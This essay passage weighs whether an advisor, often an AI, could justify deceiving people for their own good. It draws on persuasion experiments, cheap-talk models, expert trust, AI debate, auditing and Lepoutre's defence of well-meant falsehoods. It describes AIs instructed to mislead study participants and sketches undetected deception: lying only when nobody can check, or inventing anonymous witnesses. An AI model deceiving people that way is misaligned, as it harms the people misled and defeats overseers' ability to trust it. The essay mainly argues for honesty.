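In one experiment, a lie made an AI more persuasive. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had an AI argue against conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points more when people knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 points more when the researchers falsely told them they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a student. The AI had the same instructions in both cases. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, but these people's initial beliefs did not differ from those of the other participants.

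An advisor could gain the same advantage without lying about what it is, by having a real journalist present the arguments. The advantage may also not be general. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, ran a similar experiment on a wider range of beliefs and found no significant difference between an AI presented as an AI and one presented as an expert.

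A messenger from the listener's own side can be more useful still. In 2021 researchers led by the economist Bradley Larsen placed an advertisement on YouTube in American counties with low vaccination rates. It showed Donald Trump recommending the COVID-19 vaccine, as he really had. They estimated that it led to about a hundred extra vaccinations in the average county where it ran. The researchers had no need to misrepresent anything because somebody like Trump had already recommended the vaccine. Some unwelcome truths will have no such endorser, and an advisor willing to invent an endorsement would then have an advantage over an honest one.

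The advisor can also give true reasons that appeal to the listener's values. A man who doesn't care about public health may still want to depend less on the council, and testing his own water would help him do that. The evidence for this method is mixed. Hopkins and colleagues tested one AI that fitted its arguments to the Republicans' values and another that fitted its information to their particular claims, and found no significant difference. In Hackenburg and colleagues' large political study, an AI told to appeal to listeners' values was less persuasive than one simply told to be persuasive. Such appeals may be more useful for getting listeners to consider the evidence than as a substitute for it.

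Separating a fact from the policy it seems to require can also help. In 2014 the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay gave people a scientific statement about how much temperatures would rise. Among Republicans, 22 per cent agreed with the statement when it came with a proposal for government regulation, and 55 per cent agreed when it came with a free-market solution. Many who rejected it in the first case were apparently objecting to the regulation. An advisor can honestly say that the climate is warming and that people may disagree about what to do. But if regulation is the only effective response, presenting the fact and the policy as separate would be misleading, and the advisor has to let the listener dislike the conclusion.

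### People whom no accurate message reaches in time

Some listeners will not be persuaded by any of this before they have to act, but it is hard to estimate how many. In *Just the Facts*, more than three-quarters of the believers were still on the same side after one conversation with an AI, though many had become less sure. Nobody had tried a second conversation, a talk with a friend or a different kind of evidence. The result shows only that a few minutes with an AI often doesn't change which side people are on, which is much less than someone defending deception needs to show.

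The defender also needs a lie that would work on these listeners. In the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, pretending that the AI was human lowered belief further on average. It turned 18 per cent of believers into sceptics, but this was not significantly more than the 12 per cent who changed sides when they knew it was an AI. That lie was only about the speaker. None of these experiments tested an invented story about the subject on committed believers, and there are reasons to doubt that an ordinary one would work. Somebody who dismisses true evidence because it comes from a computer will probably dismiss invented evidence for the same reason. Somebody who looks for flaws in every unwelcome report can also look for them in a forged one, and may find real ones.

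A lie is more likely to work if it doesn't challenge the belief the listener wants to keep. Take the man who thinks the council invented the arsenic to sell piped water. An advisor might tell him that the councillors secretly drink rainwater and are keeping it for themselves. Because this fits his view of the council, he might put out a barrel that afternoon, and he would be safe without ever accepting that the well was dangerous.

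If the only aim is to keep him safe, though, the advisor can also do that honestly without challenging his belief. The advisor could give him the barrel, or point out that rainwater costs nothing and that the council earns nothing from it. But he might reject both because they came from the advisor, and accept the rumour because it seemed to come from a friend. The lie would then work where honesty had failed. Such people surely exist, and knowing more about them would make the advisor better at both inventing the rumour and finding honest alternatives.

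However, this lie suits only one man. His neighbour, who admires the council, would reject the rumour, though hearing it often enough might make her trust the council less for a while. A single lie for the whole town would have to suit them both, and on a divisive subject whatever flatters one group tends to offend another. The advisor could tell each group a different lie, but the man who blames the council and the families who blame the neighbouring town would soon compare notes and discover that they had heard different stories. An honest advisor can also tell different people different things, but those things can all be true at once. Lies fitted to people's loyalties are therefore more likely to work on a listener who must make one decision, alone and soon, than on a population that has to go on living together.

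## Belief on trust, and audiences that withhold it

An advisor who can't get people to follow an explanation can still ask them to take its word. Most of what people know about medicine or distant countries comes from testimony. But testimony works only on listeners who trust the speaker. The man who thinks the council invented the arsenic to sell piped water won't believe the council or an advisor it hired. A defender of noble lies could say that deception is the only option left with people like him. That depends on how people decide whom to trust, and on whether a speaker they distrust would have more success with a lie than with the truth.

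### How a novice can choose an expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice has no opinions on the subject that he would rely on, so he can't use them to check the experts' answers. The experts' arguments are little help either, because they consist largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which the novice doesn't know enough to judge true or false. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind.

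Goldman thinks this is too pessimistic. A novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a claim may still have reasons to think the expert's reasons are good. He can watch how the experts answer each other, count how many other experts agree with each of them, check their credentials, ask whether they gain from a particular answer, and find out how often they have been right before.

If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't assess any of the objections. Speed and fluency are much weaker signs of knowledge, because a well-coached witness has them too, and they are probably worthless for judging an AI system that answers everything fluently within seconds. Evidence about experts' interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the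 studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

Several experts who agree may provide no more evidence than one. Suppose a novice starts with even odds on a claim and thinks that each of two experts is right nine times in ten. If one endorses the claim, his confidence should rise to 90 per cent. If the second endorses it after working independently, it should rise to almost 99. But if the second just repeats whatever the first believes, it should stay at 90. Goldman shows that the same is true if the second repeats the first only some of the time, as long as he is no more likely to do so when the first is right. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general. It does seem to need a qualification, since people who choose their leaders carefully give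 us some evidence about those leaders by following them. The warning still applies to AI systems, because ten chatbots that learned from much the same text may agree only because they share the same mistake.

Some of this evidence is scarce when an advisor knows far more than everybody else. There may be nobody qualified to confirm its conclusions independently or to grade its expertise, so listeners would have to judge it mainly by its interests and past record.

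### How much a speaker can convey by words alone

Differing interests can keep a listener from believing a speaker, even one who is fond of them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't and wants the listener to act on it somewhat differently than the listener would choose to. Economists call this cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by talking and the listener cannot check what is said.

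Suppose the danger from a town's water is between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The townspeople want their precautions to match the danger, so at a danger of 40 they want precautions of 40. The advisor is more cautious and always wants ten points more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the precautions it wants and the precautions the townspeople take.

If people believed every number the advisor gave them, it would say 50 when the danger was 40. Knowing this, they would subtract 10. The advisor would then say 60, they would have to subtract 20, and so on, so no exact number would stay believable.

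A rougher message does. The advisor can say "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above. People who hear "low" take precautions of 15, the average for that range, and people who hear "high" take precautions of 65. When the danger is exactly 30, the advisor wants precautions of 40, which is 25 points from either response, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. Below 30 it prefers the effect of "low" and above 30 it prefers the effect of "high", so it never has a reason to use the wrong word. Two levels are the most it can convey in this example. If the advisor wanted only one extra point of caution, it could convey seven, and if it wanted 25 or more, nothing it said would be worth listening to. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found mistakes in the original proof that messages take this form, but confirmed the theorem.)

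This advisor, which is neither greedy nor hostile, thinks people should be more careful than they would choose to be if they knew the exact danger. Many noble liars think something similar. When the advisor can say only "low" or "high", its average loss is about 408. If it could commit to stating the exact figure, people would believe it and take ten points less precaution than it wanted, for a loss of 100. So even by its own standard, the advisor would lose only about a quarter as much if people knew it couldn't exaggerate.

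Most real speakers can lie, but lying troubles their conscience or harms their reputation. In the economist Navin Kartik's model of this case, *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, speakers nearly always exaggerate and listeners discount what they hear. At the top of the scale, speakers run out of stronger words, so they describe very different situations in the same way. Officials who have called every minor problem a grave threat may have no words left for a real one. If one official starts speaking plainly, people will at first discount her accurate warnings along with everyone else's exaggerated ones.

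### Evidence the listener can check

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately reached far more encouraging results for a speaker who can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify whatever the speaker reveals.

Suppose an independent laboratory has sent the advisor a certificate that grades the town's water from 1 (clean) to 10 (very dangerous). The advisor can show the certificate to the town or withhold it, but cannot forge it. Everyone knows that the advisor wants people to be as cautious as possible. An advisor with a 10 will certainly show it, so people can infer that a withheld certificate has a grade of 9 or lower. An advisor with a 9 will then show it too, since otherwise people would assume something like the average of the remaining grades. The same reasoning applies to an 8, and so on down to 1. People end up knowing the grade whether or not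 they see the certificate, and they don't have to trust the advisor.

The argument works only if the audience knows that the certificate exists. If the advisor might never have had the water tested, an empty table could mean either a clean result or no result. This problem is worse for an advisor that knows a great deal, because its listeners have little idea what it knows and so can't tell when it is withholding something. The advisor can partly solve the problem by committing early. If it announces on Monday that the laboratory will post the result on the church door on Friday, whatever it is, people can draw a conclusion if nothing is posted.

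### When a convincing argument stops being evidence

Listeners who can't check a claim often judge it by whether the argument for it convinced them. The more often a false claim would also have convinced them, the weaker this evidence is.

Suppose a speaker argues for true and false claims equally often, and convinces you of 95 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. Being convinced should raise your confidence in a claim from 50 to 90 per cent, because 95/(95 + 10) is about 0.90. Now suppose the speaker becomes much better at arguing for false claims and convinces you of 90 per cent of them. You would feel just as sure as before, but being convinced should now raise your confidence only from 50 to 51 per cent, because 95/(95 + 90) is about 0.51.

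Real persuaders fall between these two cases. In the final conversation of the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 or another participant argued against the answer a person had given to a puzzle. GPT-5 succeeded 78 per cent of the time when it was right and 63 per cent when it was wrong, while the human persuaders succeeded 65 and 33 per cent of the time. By the same arithmetic, being persuaded should move even odds to 55 per cent if the persuader is GPT-5 and to 66 per cent if it is a human. The gap between GPT-5 and the humans could be due to chance. But the humans succeeded only 26 per cent of the time when they had to argue for a wrong answer they had themselves rejected earlier, so people may be partly protected by how poorly other people lie.

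In his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes losing faith in arguments. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading several other cranks, who were nearly as convincing and contradicted one another. He decided that his sense of being convinced was useless in ancient history and that he would believe the professors. Alexander still trusts his reasoning on most subjects, but he thinks that people whom any clever talker could argue into anything are right to refuse to accept all conclusions that sound weird.

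An honest advisor with a strange but true warning will have serious trouble persuading such people. Improving the argument won't help, because they no longer treat good arguments as a sign of truth.

Ari Deller's *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026) suggests that everybody may end up in this position. Deller argues that AI will probably become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, without necessarily becoming reliably truthful. Persuasive arguments for false conclusions would then be so common that we could no longer take an argument's persuasiveness as a sign that it was a good one. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater, which removes the reason for believing a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. Even a true belief formed by listening to a good argument would no longer count as knowledge.

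McKenna (2026), in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, accepts much of this but thinks that AI could cause the problem without being extraordinarily persuasive. Deller compares arguments to diamonds, which dealers used to identify by how well they conduct heat. The test became unreliable in the 1990s, when manufacturers began mass-producing moissanite, a stone that also passes it. McKenna points out that what mattered was how much moissanite there was, not how well it passed. In the same way, AI systems that argue about as well as a good human writer could produce more arguments, on every side of every question, than anyone could examine, and today's systems can already do that.

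*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the related worry that people who know AI can argue for anything may start to resist arguments in general, and so lose much of the benefit of honest AI advice.

These worries mostly concern speakers who will argue for anything, and the 51 per cent figure also assumed a speaker as ready to argue for false claims as for true ones. Suppose instead that the speaker always argues for a claim if it is true, but only one time in ten if it is false. Your confidence after being convinced should then be 95/(95 + 9), or 91 per cent. If the speaker argues for only one false claim in a hundred, it should be 99 per cent. Nearly all of this confidence comes from what you know about the speaker's honesty, and very little from feeling convinced. An explanation from an extremely persuasive advisor therefore gives you about as much reason to believe a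 claim as its simply stating the claim would.

This gives a brilliant persuader an unusually strong reason not to lie. The clumsy speaker in the first example argues for every false claim, and when you are convinced, you can still be 90 per cent confident that the claim is true. The brilliant one has to refuse to argue for about nine in ten false claims to be equally believable. This restraint helps an honest advisor only if its listeners can find out that it is honest.

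### What people learn from an advisor's record

Jones and colleagues tested whether people notice how reliable an AI is. In their third experiment, 420 students answered puzzles about science, logic and probability and then received advice on five of them. In the first four rounds, the AI always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. The fifth puzzle was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for a wrong answer. About half the students learned the right answer after each round. The table shows how many gave in on the fifth puzzle after a conversation with the AI.

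| AI's record in the first four rounds | Students who learned the right answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

So with feedback the students relied much more on an AI that had been accurate. Without feedback, its record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment, an AI that had been wrong four times persuaded 89 per cent of students who were unsure of their answers and had no feedback. It still persuaded 61 per cent of unsure students who had feedback.

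The figure of 67 per cent shows that trust can also do harm, because those students were following bad advice. They had correctly learned that the AI was usually right, which made them easier to mislead when it was wrong.

Other students in the third experiment received only a one-line message saying what the right answer was. This was pure testimony, with nothing to judge it by, and it was much less persuasive than a conversation. With feedback and a perfect record, the one-line message changed the minds of 25 per cent of students on the last puzzle. In the earlier rounds without feedback, when the AI disagreed with a student, it was more persuasive in conversation if it was right (81 per cent) than if it was wrong (48 per cent). The one-line messages were about equally unpersuasive whether they were right or wrong. So even listeners who can't follow all of an explanation may learn something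 from hearing it.

Trust in AI advisors also started high. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before it had any record, GPT-5 won over 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisors won over 50 per cent. The participants had no money at stake in the puzzles and probably no reason to suspect anyone's motives, which makes them very different from a town that suspects its council.

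People are more guarded in surveys. In a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, 46 per cent said they were willing to trust AI systems, as did 39 per cent in advanced economies. Yet 66 per cent of all respondents used AI regularly. The interviews took place around the start of 2025, and AI systems have changed a great deal since. People may rely on advisors they say they distrust. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students rated the AI that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still took its advice on the last puzzle.

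Those students also couldn't tell why the AI had been wrong. They thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead them. People who discover a noble liar's lie may therefore take it for a mistake, which helps the liar, but they may also suspect an honest advisor of lying when it has made a mistake.

### Honest ways to earn trust

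Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose that trust in AI systems should rest on demonstrated competence, falsifiable claims, and good intellectual conduct. A very knowledgeable advisor should find it fairly easy to demonstrate competence.

Goldman explains how a novice can judge someone's record of predictions on a subject the novice doesn't understand. Most people in 2001 had no way of knowing whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. If someone keeps getting predictions like this right, novices can infer, without learning any astronomy, that she knows something.

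The advisor in the arsenic town could demonstrate its knowledge within days, rather than in 2130, by predicting which of the town's wells will fail a test next week or how high the river will be on Sunday. Ten correct yes-or-no predictions would be good evidence, because someone guessing by coin toss would get all ten right only once in 1,024 attempts.

Honesty is much harder to show in this way. An advisor who lies only when the stakes are high and nobody can check would have the same perfect record as one who never lies. Better evidence comes from occasions when the truth was inconvenient for the advisor. If it has reported its own mistakes before anyone else noticed them, or told the town that the council's new pipes leak while the council was paying it, people have some reason to think it would tell them other inconvenient truths.

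Listeners can also set advisors against each other, since an opponent of similar ability can find a weak step in an argument that the listener would have missed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI systems argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. The judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had no help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. When one AI argued alone, however, greater skill reduced the advantage of arguing for the correct answer, as Jones and colleagues point out.

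This works less well if no opponent knows nearly as much as the advisor. A second copy of the advisor could argue the other side, but it would share the first one's blind spots, and a suspicious town would want to know who had instructed it. An opponent who knows less can still notice a false quotation or an unanswered question.

An auditor can examine what listeners never see, such as the advisor's instructions and private calculations. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if audiences can't pick out inaccurate claims, the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy the systems, so someone has to check on those people too. The town would then have to trust the auditor, but only about whether the advisor has been telling people something different from what its own work indicated. The auditor wouldn't have to know whether the water is safe. The cancer drug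 studies suggest that the advisor shouldn't pay for the audit. If half the town supports the council and half suspects it, each half could appoint its own auditor, and a report signed by both would be more credible than a report from either one alone.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

Mathematics offers the clearest case of people accepting a claim without needing to trust its source. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as the newsletter *Understanding AI* reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language, and reading it at one line per second without sleeping would take more than six months.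 The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that several independent checks had found the proof correct.

Almost nobody can have understood the proof by then. Those who accepted it had to trust the core of Lean, a small program that many people have examined, and they had to be sure that the formal statement at the end of the proof was the Riemann hypothesis. They didn't have to trust Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic. Claude's persuasiveness didn't matter either, because Lean rejects a faulty step however well it is argued. People learned from the check that the hypothesis is true but not why, much as with the test strip in the arsenic town. A much shorter version, with 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported computer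 checks that confirmed both versions.

Most public questions have no such checker, because they aren't precise enough and their answers don't follow from agreed premises. Whether the well is safe depends on how much risk people are willing to take and on measurements somebody had to make. A program could verify that a conclusion follows from the laboratory's figures, but not that the sample came from the right well. Events often don't settle the matter either. Arsenic takes years to make people ill, and even then they may blame something else. Jones and colleagues make the same point about advice on money, diet and careers, where results arrive late and have many causes, and add that some historical and political questions never get a decisive answer.

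People can often still check parts of a public question, and an advisor who knows a lot can choose which parts to rely on. Suppose it has a model of how water moves through the local rock that is too complicated for most people to assess. If the model implies that three particular wells contain arsenic and four others don't, the advisor can publish the list, and people can check it by testing all seven wells, without understanding the geology.

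### When a distrusted speaker lies

Suppose the council has tried all this and the man who suspects it still won't listen. Lying to him in its own name wouldn't help. If he doesn't believe the council when it says there is arsenic in the well, he won't believe it when it says a sheep has drowned there, and he may go and check. Distrust of the speaker blocks true and false statements alike, so it can't by itself make the false ones necessary.

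A lie can get around this by hiding where it came from. People seem to judge arguments by their source. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that people who knew or suspected that an AI was taking part in a debate were more critical of the arguments. Landes (2026) cites an experiment by Elise Karinshak and colleagues in which an AI's messages about vaccines improved attitudes more than official American health material did, though people liked the messages less when they were labeled as AI-written. But Boissin and colleagues found that such labels made no significant difference. They attribute the AI's success to the facts it assembled, not to how trustworthy or impartial it seemed. If they are right, distrust of the source is less of an obstacle than it might seem for an advisor with good evidence.

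Hidden sources are more persuasive when there are many of them. An advisor could invent a dozen neighbours who all say that the water made them ill, and to the man who suspects the council, this would look like a dozen independent reports. An honest advisor can't do this, but it can give its evidence to people the man already trusts, such as a cousin who works in a laboratory, and let them check it and tell him what they found. That takes time, and he may not know anyone he trusts who could check it.

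There are probably cases in which an anonymous lie would succeed and every honest approach would fail. The most likely example is a town where earlier officials lied so often that nobody believes any identifiable source, and where the danger will arrive before anyone can test for it. Even a new advisor who had done nothing to deserve this distrust would face it. But the lie works only while its author stays hidden. Once people discover that a warning came from invented neighbours, they have reason to doubt the next warning from real ones.

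A listener may also believe a lie from someone he distrusts if it agrees with what he already believes. After the unknown engineer's warning, the homeowner who thought the dam was almost certainly safe put the chance that she was an expert at only 9 per cent. If she had told him that the dam was safe, he would have put it at 66 per cent. A distrusted advisor could likewise tell people what they want to hear until they trusted it. But it could earn the same trust honestly, by confirming some of the many true things its listeners already believe.

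That leaves lies that directly use a false belief, like the rumour about the councillors and their rainwater. Even if the rumour keeps the man safe, it confirms his low opinion of the council, so the town will probably have to start another rumour the next time it needs to warn him.

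## Whether experts must sometimes mislead in order to inform

The rumour about the councillors keeps one man safe but leaves him knowing less about his town. Most noble lies likewise get people to act well by giving them a false belief. Lepoutre defends a more unusual kind of falsehood, which experts tell because they expect it to leave the audience better informed overall. If he is right, honesty can fail to inform people as well as a falsehood would, even when the expert's only aim is to teach.

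Lepoutre objects to the principle that scientists should never, or almost never, knowingly say anything false. Many critics of the American health official who played down masks in 2020 relied on this principle, though Lepoutre doesn't defend the official. Lepoutre defines a falsehood as a statement or picture that the speaker knows is less accurate than another one readily available. The requirement that the alternative be readily available matters because every model and summary leaves something out.

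### How an inaccuracy can inform

An expert can mislead in order to inform by simplifying. For example, a globe might be shown in a single colour that changes over the years with the planet's average temperature. This misrepresents most places, since many regions are hotter or colder than the average and some have cooled. But a viewer sees at once how much and how fast the planet has warmed, which a map of every region might obscure.

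Experts can also exaggerate how much they agree. The public greatly underestimates the agreement among climate scientists, and many people take disagreement among scientists as a sign of bad science, so scientific panels sometimes mask their disagreements. Suppose most members of a panel expect the sea to rise by about 50 centimetres, but one member who expects 90 keeps quiet, and the panel announces 50 as its position. The announcement is literally true, but it suggests that the members agree more than they do. Lepoutre thinks this can help the public correctly believe that strong evidence supports the estimate.

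A third method is to make the subject familiar, for instance by telling the history of climate research as a story with a few heroes and villains, or by comparing the atmosphere to a greenhouse. The greenhouse comparison helps people understand that the atmosphere traps heat, but it also hides the oceans' role and makes the warming seem faster than it is.

Lepoutre's main example combines all three. In 1985 scientists reported that the ozone layer, which protects us from ultraviolet radiation, had become very thin over Antarctica, though it had not disappeared. According to the historian Sebastian Grevsmuhl, a referee objected to the word "hole" in the title of one early paper, and the title was changed to say "decrease". A simple graph showed the decline accurately, but nobody looking at it would have seen a hole. NASA's satellite picture gave a single colour to each broad range of measurements,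 so the thinning layer looked like a patch with a sharp edge. People already knew from science fiction what a hole in a shield means. Grevsmuhl argues that the image was crucial in teaching the public about the danger. Governments soon agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible.

That result is impressive, but it is one case, and nobody knows how well an equally striking picture of a thin patch would have worked.

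### When the audience takes it literally

A simplification that everybody recognises is not dishonest, so Lepoutre has to show that undisclosed falsehoods can teach people too. He considers an argument from schools, where teachers present Newton's laws of motion although physicists have replaced them with better theories. He rejects it because teachers often say that a theory is out of date, or explain this in a later year, and pupils learn to expect it.

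Lepoutre himself argues that these methods work by making some features of a subject easier to see, whether or not anyone notices the distortion. Someone who believes there is a literal hole in the ozone layer still learns that the layer has a dangerous weakness and roughly where it is. Lepoutre counts their false belief as a drawback, and he suggests weighing the truth they learn against the truth they miss by how much each explains. Severe ozone depletion helps explain a higher risk of skin cancer and damage to plankton, while the fact that some ozone remains explains much less.

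This works well for ozone, but which truths are minor depends on what the listener has to decide. A council choosing the height of a sea wall may need the hidden estimate of 90 centimetres more than the published one of 50. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, quotes the economist Dani Rodrik on a similar habit among his colleagues. They disagree about the effects of trade agreements in seminars, but believe that in public "you should never provide ammunition to the barbarians," meaning people who don't understand the gains from trade. The caveats they leave out could matter a great deal to someone whose job depends on such an agreement.

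Lepoutre accepts a version of the necessity condition. Experts should not use an undisclosed falsehood if they could teach the same thing accurately, and he names four factors that make this harder:

- The matter is complicated.
- The public knows little about it or is misinformed.
- The matter is urgent.
- Other influential speakers are spreading misunderstanding.

He thinks all four often apply to climate change. A panel could report its disagreements and explain that good scientists often disagree, but that is a difficult point, and philosophers still argue about when disagreement should reduce our confidence. The philosopher Karen Kovaka suggests that school science makes the point harder to understand by celebrating lone dissenters like Galileo. Opponents of climate policy also publicise every dissenting scientist they can find.

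### A false picture of science

Lepoutre builds on an argument from the philosopher Stephen John's *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018). John argues that people who accept a scientific claim on trust assume both that claims meeting scientific standards deserve belief and that scientific institutions work well enough for their announcements to meet those standards. Climate sceptics usually accept the first assumption but doubt the second.

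But many people judge those institutions by what John, quoted in *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts*, calls "extremely idealised and unrealistic normative models of scientific inquiry." For example, they may think that good science delivers certainty and never has to revise its results. Someone who believes this will conclude that something is wrong when they see how scientists ordinarily work. The public saw some of this work in 2009, when somebody released the emails of a group of climate scientists. One email described using a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline", and another promised to keep two papers out of an official report. As Moore says, closer inspection found nothing like fraud, but many readers were outraged.

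John concludes that scientists may sometimes "well-lead" the public, which is the benevolent counterpart of misleading it. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, discusses John's example of a shepherd who sees one wolf attacking the sheep and shouts that there is a pack. The townspeople are wrong about the number of wolves, but they correctly believe that the sheep are in danger. But John opposes "wishful speaking", in which scientists assert poorly established claims for the sake of something other than knowledge. Figdor replies that the shepherd is doing much the same, since his real aim is to save the sheep and he uses his neighbours' beliefs to do it.

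The shepherd's excuse also holds only if no true statement would have brought the townspeople running. For example, "It has killed two already" might have brought them, if that were true.

The idea that most people need a less accurate version of the truth is centuries old. In the *Decisive Treatise*, written in the late twelfth century, the Andalusian philosopher and judge Averroes divides people into three classes by how they come to believe things. A few can follow strict proofs, others are convinced by debate from accepted opinions, and the majority respond only to rhetoric and images. For example, scripture describes God as being in heaven. Averroes thought that philosophers could know this was not literally true, but that most people couldn't believe in something they couldn't picture. He wanted philosophers to keep their interpretation to themselves, because someone who gave up the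 image and couldn't follow the proof would have no reason left to believe. He compares anyone who reveals it to a man who tells patients that their doctor's simple rules aren't strictly correct, so that they stop following the rules without learning any medicine.

Averroes did not consider this lying, because he thought all three classes receive the same truth in the form that suits them. His argument is strongest if people can't change class. He thought people differ by nature in how they can be convinced, but he had never seen what they could learn if every citizen had a patient private tutor.

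Experts can also be badly wrong about what ordinary people can cope with. Moore recalls a 1961 survey in which about 90 per cent of doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Some feared, without evidence, that patients would kill themselves. When researchers repeated the survey in the late 1970s, 97 per cent preferred to tell. Treatment had improved by then, but it's hard to believe that patients had changed that much.

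Moore's other objection is that well-leading works only on people who already trust the speaker, and only if the speaker doesn't admit to it, so it does little to overcome distrust, which was the problem in John's example. Moore also thinks John imagines each citizen inspecting science alone. In practice people rely on others to do it, such as a newspaper, an elected representative or a campaign group. During the AIDS epidemic, activists learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them, and many patients trusted the activists' judgement. The leaked climate emails led to eight investigations, including one by a committee of the British parliament. So distrust can produce closer scrutiny, which gives experts a reason to behave well.

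### Autonomy, trust and accountability

Lepoutre agrees that undisclosed falsehoods are often deceptive, but answers three objections to them. The first is that deception threatens autonomy, because deceived people reason from worse evidence, may act against their own goals, and can become tools of the deceiver. Lepoutre replies that the falsehoods he defends usually help people pursue their goals. Someone will plan better if she knows that the climate is warming, whether she cares most about wildlife or industry. He adds that a patient might reasonably agree in advance to be told something false by her doctor if it would help her make a better-informed decision. But he concedes that the falsehood still bypasses her judgement while she is forming the belief.

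Asking people in advance to consent to being misled can make the deception ineffective. If a panel announced that it sometimes exaggerates its agreement for the public's benefit, listeners would discount every consensus it reported. So the panel can only guess whether people would consent, and experts who want to deceive are not well placed to judge this.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk thinks scientists should not tell noble lies, because people who discover the lies will stop believing scientists. She would have scientists publish their dissenting opinions and let citizens deliberate about them. Lepoutre replies that discovering a lie does less damage when the motive was kind, as when friends lie to someone about a surprise party. He admits that hostile commentators may persuade the public that the motive was sinister. He also argues that honesty can reduce trust, and that trust in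 scientists remains fairly high although they already hide some disagreements. That last argument is weak, as he partly recognises, since trust may have survived because few people have noticed the hiding.

The third objection is that citizens can't hold experts to account for falsehoods they don't know about. Lepoutre proposes a committee of scientifically literate advisers, or of citizens chosen by lot and given some training, which would compare a panel's findings with its public statements and expose any abuse. He points out that many democratic theorists already accept private deliberation under similar safeguards. But people who believe an undisclosed falsehood depend much more on the committee, because, unlike people kept out of a private meeting, they don't know that anything has been withheld from them.

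### What disclosure costs

Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) says that institutions which limit openness to preserve trust often lose it. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) supports this in part. It reports experiments in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes received either vague reassurance about a vaccine or a clear description of its good or bad features. Clear information about drawbacks made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness, and it reduced trust and made people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

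Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports that clear information about neutral and positive features increased support for vaccination. Petersen adds that people who hesitate after hearing about a real drawback have a reason, so the authorities can still explain why vaccination may be advisable. The authorities would presumably find it harder to answer someone who feels vaguely misled.

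Disclosure therefore made people less willing to be vaccinated, and an advisor who needs everyone vaccinated within days might not think the gain in trust makes up for that. The study compared clear descriptions with vague ones and did not test a specific lie. If a liar had described a flawed vaccine in the same words that made people more willing to take a good one, they would probably have responded the same way until they discovered the lie.

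*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a November 2020 experiment on how people react when an official estimate turns out to be wrong. 328 British adults were asked to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine. Half heard a confident statement that it was 60 per cent effective. The others heard that it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. The two groups were equally willing to be vaccinated and equally trusting, so hiding the uncertainty gained nothing even at the start. Everyone then read that the best research put the figure nearer to 40 per cent. Trust and willingness fell in both groups, but each fell about a third of a standard deviation further among those who had heard the confident version. The announcement was imaginary,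 and the confident version was not a flagrant lie.

*Lying increases trust in science* argues that disclosing good news raises trust and disclosing bad news lowers it, so an institution could keep trust high by reporting only good news, even if that meant lying. It recommends correcting the public's idealised picture of science instead. This seems to contradict Petersen and colleagues, who found that disclosing a vaccine's drawbacks raised trust. Perhaps both are right about different kinds of bad news. Admitting to a side effect shows that an authority is candid, but admitting to its own mistake also gives people a reason to trust it less.

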